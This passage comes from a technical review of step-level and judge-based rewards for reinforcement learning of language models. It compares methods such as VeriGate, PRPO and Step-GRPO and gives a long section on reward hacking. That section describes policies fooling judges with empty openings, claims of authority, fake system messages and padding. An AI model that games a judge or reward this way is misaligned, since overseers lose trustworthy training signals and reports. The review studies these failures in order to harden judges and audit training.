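But these gains are too small to rely on. The GSM8K test had 100 problems, so the mix's 7-point gain over the outcome reward is only about 1.2 standard errors. If the MATH test was the same size, the conditional mix's gain is about 1.0 standard errors over the outcome reward and 1.3 over the even mix. The 7 points that the students credit to calibration are also about one standard error. The clearest results are that correctness alone fell 16 points below the outcome reward (2.4 standard errors) and the full score fell 16 points below the even mix (2.6). So there is reasonable evidence that this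 judge can't replace the answer check, but little that it improves on it. In a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions.

DLRR's outcome-reward baseline is also suspiciously low. In VeriGate, plain GRPO took the same model to 92.3% on GSM8K, 18 points higher. A token limit or a fault in reading the final answers might explain the gap. If so, a reward could raise DLRR's accuracy by changing how the policy presents its answers, without improving its reasoning.

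The runs were also short, with 100 to 200 updates of at most eight problems each. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed, frozen model. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the policy may not have changed much, so it is harder to attribute differences of 16 points to the reward.

The students report reward hacking because training with the full score gave higher rewards but lower test accuracy than training with the outcome reward. This is weak evidence, since partial credit raises the average reward even if the solutions stay the same. For the four example solutions, the average is 0.50 under the outcome reward and 0.56 under correctness only. The samples the students read are better evidence, because long, fluent solutions with wrong answers often scored well. Controlled experiments that test whether judges can be fooled can measure this more reliably.

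### Posterior-GRPO: rating the reasoning behind working programs

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, used the same condition as DLRR's conditional mix, but for writing programs. (This is a different Fan from the one whose judge learned from final verdicts.) The reward is

R = F + O + O·T,

where F is 1 for a valid format, O is 1 if the program passes every test, and T, between 0 and 1, rates the reasoning. In the right format, a program that passes earns between 2 and 3, and one that fails earns 1. T can therefore separate solutions in a group where every program works, but it can't lift a failed program above a working one.

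T is a single score for the whole reasoning, not a set of step scores. It comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to prefer the better of two versions of the reasoning for a problem. A larger model wrote the original reasoning, then an improved version and a deliberately degraded one.

The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions per problem. Its average over nine coding scores was 50.4 before training, 54.9 with GRPO on test results and 57.4 with Posterior-GRPO. About two-thirds of the 2.5-point gain over GRPO comes from the easy and medium parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The percentages there correspond to only seven more problems solved. Most of the other scores rose slightly, and none fell.

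In a later version of the paper, titled *ReCode*, Fan and colleagues tested T without the condition that every test pass. When they added T to every solution's reward, T rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while accuracy stagnated. Weighting T by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as requiring every test to pass. Each run lasted 500 steps with the same policy, so this is better evidence for the condition than DLRR's comparison.

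The later version also reports a gain in mathematics, even though it used the same scoring model, which was trained on coding problems. The average over three benchmarks was 51.5, compared with 48.0 for plain GRPO. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 83.0%, and the 6.6-point gain on AIME 2024 is equivalent to solving two more problems.

Step scores can also be conditional on success without changing how solutions are ranked. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), a judge scores steps only in repairs that compile. The scores don't enter the GRPO normalisation, and only divide a solution's credit among its steps. This avoids one problem with DLRR and Posterior-GRPO, which rank right solutions against each other and so make some of them less likely. But if higher-scoring steps always get more weight, a negative advantage will penalise a solution's best steps most,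 so the weighting needs to depend on the sign of the advantage.

### All right or all wrong?

VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, follows the opposite rule and uses step scores only in groups where every answer is wrong. It skips groups where every answer is right because the policy already solves those problems. The table gives the average over six benchmarks for their 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

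| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 24.8 |
| Step-level credit only | 21.7 |
| Step-level credit, only in all-wrong groups (VeriGate) | 27.8 |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |

VeriGate thus improves on the outcome reward by 3.0 points, and by 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The gains of 20% and 12% mentioned earlier are averages of relative improvements. For the smaller policy, two-thirds of that 20% comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

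DLRR and VeriGate agree that step scores shouldn't overrule the answer check, but they differ on what to do when every answer is wrong. This is the only case where step scores can help with problems the policy never solves, but it also leaves no correct answer to reveal the judge's mistakes. VeriGate's PRM may rank wrong solutions better because it was trained on mathematics, while DLRR used a small general-purpose model. Unlike DLRR, VeriGate also gives each step its own advantage.

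*ReCode* doesn't settle the question, because adding T in every group also affects groups with both right and wrong answers. A failed program with perfectly rated reasoning would get the same reward as a working one whose reasoning gets 0. DLRR's pairs isolate the all-wrong case almost completely, but the experiment is too small. A better test would train the same starting policy four times with the same judge, using its scores in all-right groups, in all-wrong groups, in both and in neither.

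### PRPO: adding the outcome to every segment

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use step scores in every group and keep them separate. Their PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gives each segment of a solution a score s between 0 and 1. The advantage of every token in the segment is

A = (s − 0.5)/0.289 + (o − mean(o)),

where o is the solution's outcome reward, +1 or −1, less a penalty for solutions of more than 1,024 tokens. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. For the four solutions, with scores of 1 and 0, this gives:

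| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.73 | +2.73 | +2.73 |
| B | +2.73 | −0.73 | +2.73 |
| C | +0.73 | +0.73 | −2.73 |
| D | −2.73 | −2.73 | −2.73 |

PRPO penalises B's mistake and rewards C's good steps, whereas CAPO's usual weighting does neither. PRPO does both because the difference between a right and a wrong step (3.46) is larger than that between a right and a wrong answer (2). For the same reason, an approved step always gets a positive advantage in this group, even if the answer is wrong.

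*BoT-GRPO* (2026) also adds an outcome reward to a step score for each token, but in mathematics it sets every step score after the first mistake to zero. B's verdicts would become 1, 0, 0, so its correction would earn no step credit.

When Ding and colleagues trained a policy on step scores alone, its responses got shorter until they were meaningless strings. The researchers suggest that low scores early in a solution make the policy less likely to reach the later steps. If ten early tokens each have an advantage of −0.2 and the next has +1, the total is −1, so the update makes the whole passage less likely. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument for this explanation is incomplete.

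PRPO splits solutions where the policy is least certain of the next token, using up to five such points at least ten tokens apart. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% with these splits, 29.8% with equal-length segments and 2.4% with random ones. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to badly placed segments, which contain both right and wrong reasoning. But six segments chosen by uncertainty will often mix the two as well. Another possibility is that the PRM scores text cut off mid-sentence far below 0.5, making most advantages negative, and the policy collapses as it did without the outcome term. Reporting the average segment score under each rule would help test this.

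The comparison with other rewards is much closer. PRM-Avg adds the average step score to the outcome reward, much like DLRR's even mix.

| Reward | MATH-500, 1.5B policy | MATH-500, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| PRM-Avg | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

Every method that used the PRM beat the outcome reward, though PRPO's 3.2-point lead with the smaller policy is only about one standard error. PRPO solved two more problems than PRM-Avg with the smaller policy and five more with the larger one, so computing separate advantages for each segment added little to a simple average.

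These figures also come from runs that were stopped early, which can hide a later collapse. Replacing the fixed constants with the group's own mean and standard deviation gave 64.0%, almost the same as PRPO, but accuracy in that run fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Ding and colleagues attribute the collapse to relative scoring, which heavily penalizes an acceptable step when the others score slightly higher.

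### Step-GRPO: a weighted average of step scores

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, return to a response-level reward but change how the step scores are averaged. The PRM gives step i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1. Counting from i = 0, each score gets a bonus for coming early:

Qᵢ = pᵢ + 1/√(i + 1).

The merged reward for n steps is

r = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·pⱼ / (n·ln(n + e)), with aᵢⱼ = exp(QᵢQⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(QᵢQₖ/T),

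and T = 0.3. The total reward combines format, the answer check and r in the ratio 1:4:3.

The weights a grow with the score, so the worst steps count least, although Li and colleagues say the weights reduce reward hacking by emphasising critical steps. With scores of 1 and 0, A gets 0.574, B 0.567, C 0.566 and D 0, so a single mistake lowers the result by about 1%. PURE instead gives the lowest score the most weight. Step-GRPO's formula is closer to taking the highest score, an approach that barely improved the policy in Li and colleagues' own comparison.

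The logarithm in the formula penalises long solutions. A flawless solution earns 0.76 with one step, 0.57 with three, 0.39 with ten and 0.29 with thirty. This discourages padding but also rewards a policy for writing the whole solution as one step, as happened with one of ScalePRM's rewards. In training, the two versions with these weights shortened solutions, while those using the minimum, mean or maximum steadily lengthened them. If those simpler rules lacked the logarithm, the logarithm may explain more of Step-GRPO's advantage than the weights do.

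The best model started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500. Training cost $38. The main results compare it with other teams' models, not with the same training run without the PRM term, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from step scores. The closest control used an outcome reward scaled by length.

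### Program checks for long agent tasks

An agent's steps often leave evidence that a program can check without a judge. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, used such checks for agents that search, run code or inspect images. The program looks up whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited passage, for example, or reruns code to confirm its recorded output. The reward for step t is

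r_t = w·E + (1 − w)·p_t,

where p_t is the step's share of the checks passed, and E, the outcome reward, counts only at the last step. A step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.

The first 50 of 500 updates use only the outcome reward, E. After that, each group gets a random w between 0 and 1, which weights E by w and the checks by 1 − w. When every answer in a group has the same outcome, only the checks affect the comparison, as with tied pairs in DLRR. In mixed groups, a low w can put a wrong answer first. If a right solution's checks total 0.4 and a wrong one's total 0.9, the wrong one ranks higher whenever w is below ⅓, which is the case for a third of such groups.

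It is therefore important that wrong solutions can't easily pass the checks, but in mathematics the checks cover very little. One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all whole-number sequences that start at 4, rise by a constant amount and contain both 24 and 34. The possible increases are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the answer is 178. The program checks only the arithmetic. If the policy forgot the increase of 5, it could write 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 and 3 × 4 + 9 × 13 = 129. Both equations are correct, so the wrong answer would pass every check.

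Xu and colleagues also trained the policy, Qwen3.5-4B, with the same outcome reward plus step scores from a larger judge, Qwen3.5-9B. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The average covers HotpotQA and four other tests.

| Training | HotpotQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.78 | 38.81 |
| Outcome reward | 57.73 | 44.95 |
| Outcome reward and judge | 58.28 | 46.44 |
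| Outcome reward and program checks | 60.18 | 48.02 |

HotpotQA has 7,405 test questions, so this is a much stronger test than DLRR's. The program checks beat the outcome reward by about three standard errors, while the judge beat it by 0.55 points, which is within the noise. The judge did beat the outcome reward on all five benchmarks, and it beat the program checks on visual mathematics, where those checks can't measure whether the policy has understood an image. All these runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

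HotpotQA also lists the sentences that support each answer, so Xu and colleagues could replace the checks with a comparison against those sentences. Combined with the outcome reward, this comparison raised accuracy to 61.40%. Without the outcome reward, accuracy reached only 47.27%, half a point above the untrained policy.

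## Experiments on models that learn to fool a judge

Researchers found most of the reward hacking described so far in training runs meant to test something else. Three studies focus on it. In all three, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer rather than a score for each step, so the results apply only partly to step scores.

If a policy happens to write something worthless and the judge approves it, training makes the policy more likely to write it again. The mechanism is the same whether the judge approved an answer or a step.

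Error rates measured on complete answers don't carry over to the scoring of individual steps. A judge can correctly approve a bare opening sentence as a first step, because many good solutions begin that way, even though accepting the same sentence as a complete answer would be a mistake. A policy can therefore earn step scores for writing almost nothing, as PURE's policy did, even if the judge never errs.

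Scoring steps rather than whole answers also changes how much reward the policy gains from a judge's mistake. When a judge of whole answers wrongly accepts one, the policy gets the full reward. Suppose a judge of steps misses each wrong step 20% of the time, and a solution has three wrong steps. If the reward is the lowest step score, the policy gets the full reward only if the judge misses all three, which happens 0.8% of the time if its errors are independent. If the reward is the average step score, each missed error raises the reward.

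The most direct evidence on step scores comes from trained PRMs. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM as the only reward. In one experiment, the reward was the last step's score from a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. In the other, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same opening sentence, which contains no mathematics and therefore no errors.

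Accuracy is low partly because a model of this size solves few AIME problems under any reward. A run with an outcome reward would have shown how much accuracy could improve.

### Biases a policy can use

A policy can exploit a judge's bias when it can vary the feature that the judge favours. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one added formatting such as headings and lists. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the plain or shorter one.

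| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The order of the two answers, which is known to bias older judges, had little effect (0.04 at most). For four of the five judges, formatting had the largest effect, if Llama's similar scores count as a tie. Formatting may make an answer easier to read, but two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Each length score is based on 50 pairs, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance.

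Pairs of equal quality resemble a GRPO group in which every solution gets the same verdict. In both cases, a slight preference decides the ranking, as with ScalePRM's step inflation.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that step scores are more open to length hacking than scores for whole answers, citing token counts that vary more at the step level (a standard deviation of 71.7, compared with 50.6 for whole solutions). This variation suggests a noisier signal, but it doesn't show that a policy exploited the signal. The policies that padded their solutions under ScalePRM are better evidence of length hacking.

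Judges may also prefer their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They compared how often each model chose its own answer with a baseline that excluded its own answers. More capable models were no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge rate several qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10, so a style that both models score highly would count as quality.

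GRPO samples all the solutions in a group from the same policy and subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward, so a judge's uniform preference for that policy's style would cancel out. The preference would affect training only if some solutions read more like the judge's own writing than others, in which case training would push the policy toward the judge's style.

A bias that barely affects scores on ordinary solutions can still matter in training. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording existing solutions without changing the mathematics barely changed PRM scores, but rewording solutions from a policy trained on the Skywork PRM's scores lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork PRM, which may explain part of the difference.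 Rewarding a policy for how a judge rates its visible reasoning may also make that reasoning less informative to people who read it to oversee the model.

### Empty answers that a large judge accepted

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the problem they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO, and using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge to compare each response with a reference answer. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other problems, the model wrote only openings that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge accepted about 90% of them.

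The team then tested several judges on ten empty answers, which were punctuation, a blank space or short opening phrases in several languages. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 12.6%. These judges all had the reference answer in their prompts.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own result instead of with the policy's response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt lowered the large judge's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. But a judge of reasoning steps needs the question, so this remedy helps little with step scores.

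### Predicting which loophole a policy finds

A judge can have many flaws without a policy exploiting all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one comes first from two measurements made before training. One is p, the share of the starting policy's responses that fit a certain pattern, such as a claim to be right with no working. The other is f, the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Each training step samples 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

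exposure = 256 · p · f.

Two of the runs show why both factors matter. They used the same judge, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Run | Pattern | p | f | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| First | Claim to be right, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Second | Claim to be right, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Second | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

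In the first run, the claim with no working fooled the judge more easily, but the policy wrote the claim of authority 3.6 times as often and exploited that first. In the second run, the policy wrote the fake system message more often, but the judge was three times as likely to accept the other pattern, and the policy exploited that one. Neither the false-positive rate nor the frequency alone would have predicted the outcome of both runs.

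The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges and 14 patterns. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and all the judges had access to a reference answer. Four judges were each used in three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three judges were each used in three runs on hard problems only, and the remaining three runs were controls. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that fit it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

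The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequent in only 2. The runs began from only three starting policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues also made six more starting policies, including the two in the table, and recorded a prediction for each before training. All six predictions were correct about both the pattern and the range of training steps in which its frequency would start to rise sharply.

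Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting which patterns a policy exploits at all. Given an exploited pattern and an unexploited one, exposure ranks them correctly 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation, and if anything, policies exploited the more accurate judges more.

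Patterns with higher exposure also took off sooner. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but 1.92 isn't necessarily a safe level, because training lasted only 300 steps. According to the paper's fitted curve, a pattern with an exposure of 1 would need about 280 steps to take off, so patterns with exposures below 1.92 might also take off with longer training.

Exposure predicts only which exploit the model learns first. In three of the six additional runs, the second pattern later replaced the first. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can receive a positive advantage.

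The main limitation is that the team planted the patterns. It fine-tuned the starting policies on examples in which it had replaced about a quarter of the answers with the patterns (3% to 3.8% in the six additional runs). Before this fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted any pattern, and their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. The three control runs, which had no planted patterns, showed no exploitation.

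The experiment therefore shows which loophole becomes dominant once a policy already uses several, but not how a policy starts using them. The policies trained with PURE and ScalePRM found their exploits without having them planted, perhaps because harmless openings and extra steps are already common in ordinary solutions. Step scores also give a policy more chances to find an exploit, since 256 six-step responses contain 1,536 scored steps, although each step may earn only part of a solution's reward.

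### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In each of twelve pairs, two runs had the same judge and starting policy and differed only in the problems. One run used hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and the other used easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

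Lyu and colleagues explain this with the GRPO formula. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The 7 and 8 appear because the training software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.

| Responses accepted | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 |
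| 5 of 8 | +0.72 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.54 |

Suppose a group contains one worthless response that the judge accepts. That response gets an advantage of +1.62 if one other response is right, as on a hard problem, but only +0.54 if five others are right. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. These rates correspond to advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

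The size of the advantage isn't the whole explanation, because the judge also rejects some responses with the same pattern, and these get negative advantages. On average, the advantage of a pattern is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For the claim of authority, with f = 0.61, this is about +0.98 when q is 0.21 but −0.06 when q is 0.64. On easy problems, the judge accepts the policy's ordinary answers slightly more often than it accepts this claim, so training mildly discourages the claim. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

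This is a problem for VeriGate and SGPO because they use step scores in groups where every solution is wrong, and a judge's mistake is rewarded most in those groups. If a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts accepts one of eight wrong solutions, that solution gets an advantage of +2.47 and the other seven get negative advantages.

### Fluent solutions with a wrong sum

Policies can fool a judge that has no reference answer even without planted patterns. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's school math problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without writing out their reasoning. The reward was based on the probability of a yes.

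The table shows some of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, plus a control in which the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy and acceptance are for the same 200 test problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Reward | Policy | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
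| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| True answers | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | no judge |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | no judge |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. DLRR's policies were also less accurate when trained on step scores alone than when trained on an outcome reward, but that experiment was much smaller.

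On a larger test of 500 problems, training on true answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from true answers, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge. The falls to 9% and 2% are stronger evidence about the judges, because training on true answers caused no such drop.

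A team that watched only accuracy on the solutions sampled for training would have thought the judge was working. This accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these rises and found that they came mostly from the policy sampling its most likely answer more consistently, not from that answer getting better. The same happened early in training with true answers.

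One of the accepted solutions answers a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question is how many pictures they drew in total.

| Step | Calculation in the solution | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's pictures | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| Quincy's pictures | 8 + 20 = 28 | 28 |
| Total | 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 | 41 |

The only error is in the last sum, and the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. A perfect judge would score the steps 1, 1 and 0, as in Solution C, so averaging the step scores would still give the policy partial credit.

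Asking for a verdict on each step might help a judge notice such a slip, but the model behind this judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did poorly on ProcessBench. Most of the accepted errors were also less simple than that. In a sample of 220 accepted solutions marked as wrong, the first error was a wrong set-up in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Checking each calculation separately wouldn't reveal a wrong set-up, a limit it shares with the program checks on agents' arithmetic.

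### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Wang wanted to know whether the speed and extent of the hacking depend on the judge alone or on how much better the judge is than the policy. To measure the extent, let f₀ be the judge's false-positive rate before training and f its rate later. The fooled fraction is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, so h was 0.37.

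The gap is the judge's skill at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, minus the policy's accuracy, both in log-odds. It was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. h reached 0.5 after about 26 training steps in the first pairing and 90 in the second, although the first should have taken at least as long as the second if the gap determined how quickly a policy learned to fool its judge.

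This comparison is evidence against the gap being the only explanation, but the study can't separate the effects of the gap and the judge's skill more generally. Over all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with the gap, but the uncertainty range for the difference between those correlations includes zero. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's skill minus one of two constants, so the two measures rise and fall together. Neither measure was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

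The study also did not properly test a judge weaker than the policy. One judge had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 1.5 billion, but it solved 58.5% of the test problems, close to the policy's 61%, and came from a different model generation. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its judge.

### Better judges

Within each model family, larger judges were harder to fool. With the smaller policy, the final fooled fraction was 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 for the 3-billion one and 0.37 for the 7-billion one. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the fraction reached 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. By the end, even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers.

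Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast between small and large judges in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, whose method is also known as RLSR. They first used Qwen2.5-7B as both the policy and a fixed judge on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The policy learned to fool the judge under three of four prompts. Under the fourth, which was the most explicit, it improved about as much as when a program checked the answers.

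GPT-4o then judged another 7-billion-parameter policy on problems from a university integration contest. The policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scores only 42% on these problems. So a judge can be useful without being the better solver, at least where checking is easier than solving. Simonds and colleagues say that GPT-4o resisted manipulation under various prompts, but they give no figures. The task and the policy changed as well as the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's size.

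In both experiments, the judge read only the final answer, which kept the policy from swaying it with explanations. A judge that scores steps can't be protected this way, because it has to score the explanations.

Large judges did less well on empty answers, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was much easier to fool than the 7-billion one. Newer models do better, but a single pattern that gets through may be enough for a model in training to exploit. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, rejected nearly all of the 14 patterns but accepted one of them on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

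Having the judge write out its reasoning and vote over five attempts wasn't a reliable fix either. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it lowered the large judge's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Hardened training data

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty answers. They took 160,000 labelled examples and added 20,000 solutions that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and agreed with human verdicts about as well as before.

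Most of this improvement came from the original examples. A judge trained on those alone had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These figures come from testing the hardened judge on fixed answers, not from training a policy against it. Training results in the study by Lyu and colleagues offer some support, though. One judge, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy did not exploit it in any of the six runs with that judge. But training a judge for accuracy can evidently create new weaknesses, since another specialised judge was easier to exploit than the model it was trained from, despite being more accurate (97.9% compared with 93.3%).

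The method is hard to apply to step scores, because a judge trained to reject opening sentences would penalise good first steps. Training on examples of empty answers also wouldn't help the judge detect fluent solutions with a wrong set-up.

### Audits before training

Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 responses from each starting policy to measure exposure, about 5% of what one training run generates. But the results don't support fixing loopholes one at a time. When the team blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, use of another rose sharply only 10 to 20 training steps later than use of the original had. When they instead blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy exploited the same pattern as before.

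This kind of audit also covers only the patterns on its list. The 14 patterns exclude any response with real mathematical work, so the audit would miss the wrong solutions that fooled the judges in Wang's experiment. A simple alternative for those is to measure how well the judge separates the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. This measure correctly predicted how three new judges would rank by fooled fraction, but a random guess would be right one time in six.

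Tiwari and colleagues recommend trial training runs before a PRM goes into use. A trial on problems with known answers can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated. Even a short trial can catch the worst ones, since one of their two policies collapsed within 100 training steps. But a short trial could also make a judge look safer than it is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge took far longer to fool, and h never reached 0.5 in three of its four runs with the smaller policy.

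## Dense rewards compared with plain GRPO at equal compute

Scoring steps takes compute that plain GRPO could use for more solutions and more updates. Comparisons by number of training steps, such as those in PURE and RL Tango, don't count this extra compute. Singh and colleagues counted it in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their main dense reward came from sampled continuations, and they didn't test a language-model judge, so the study is better evidence about how to compare rewards than about how well a judge would do.

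### Credit from sampled continuations

StepWiser used Monte Carlo step values to label a judge's training data, whereas Singh and colleagues used them directly as a reward. They cut each solution at five fixed token positions, which gives six segments, and sampled four continuations from each cut. Segment s gets the credit

c_s = p_s − p_(s−1),

where p_s is the success rate of the continuations from the end of segment s. The starting value p₀ is always 0.5, and the value at the end of the solution is 1 or 0, depending on the final answer. Each token's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage plus its segment's credit.

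The table applies this to Solutions B and C, treating each step as a segment. The success rates after the first two steps are invented.

| Solution | Success rate, start to end | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5, 0.875, 0.75, 1 | +0.375, −0.125, +0.25 | +1.38, +0.88, +1.25 |
| C | 0.5, 0.875, 1, 0 | +0.375, +0.125, −1 | −0.63, −0.88, −2.00 |

B's wrong subtraction now gets a smaller advantage than the steps around it, and C's last step gets most of the penalty. But no advantage changes sign, so training still reinforces "102 − 2 = 98" and penalises C's two good steps.

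Singh and colleagues gave every method the same budget, measured in tokens and in time. The token budget counts every token generated during training, including continuations. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it was 12.25 million tokens, which is what training with the Monte Carlo reward generates in about 50 updates. The time budget counts GPU-hours for generation, scoring and updates. The team recorded each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in advance, but in its own repository rather than a public registry. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on 200 held-out MATH problems, with eight solutions sampled for each.

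### How the ranking reversed

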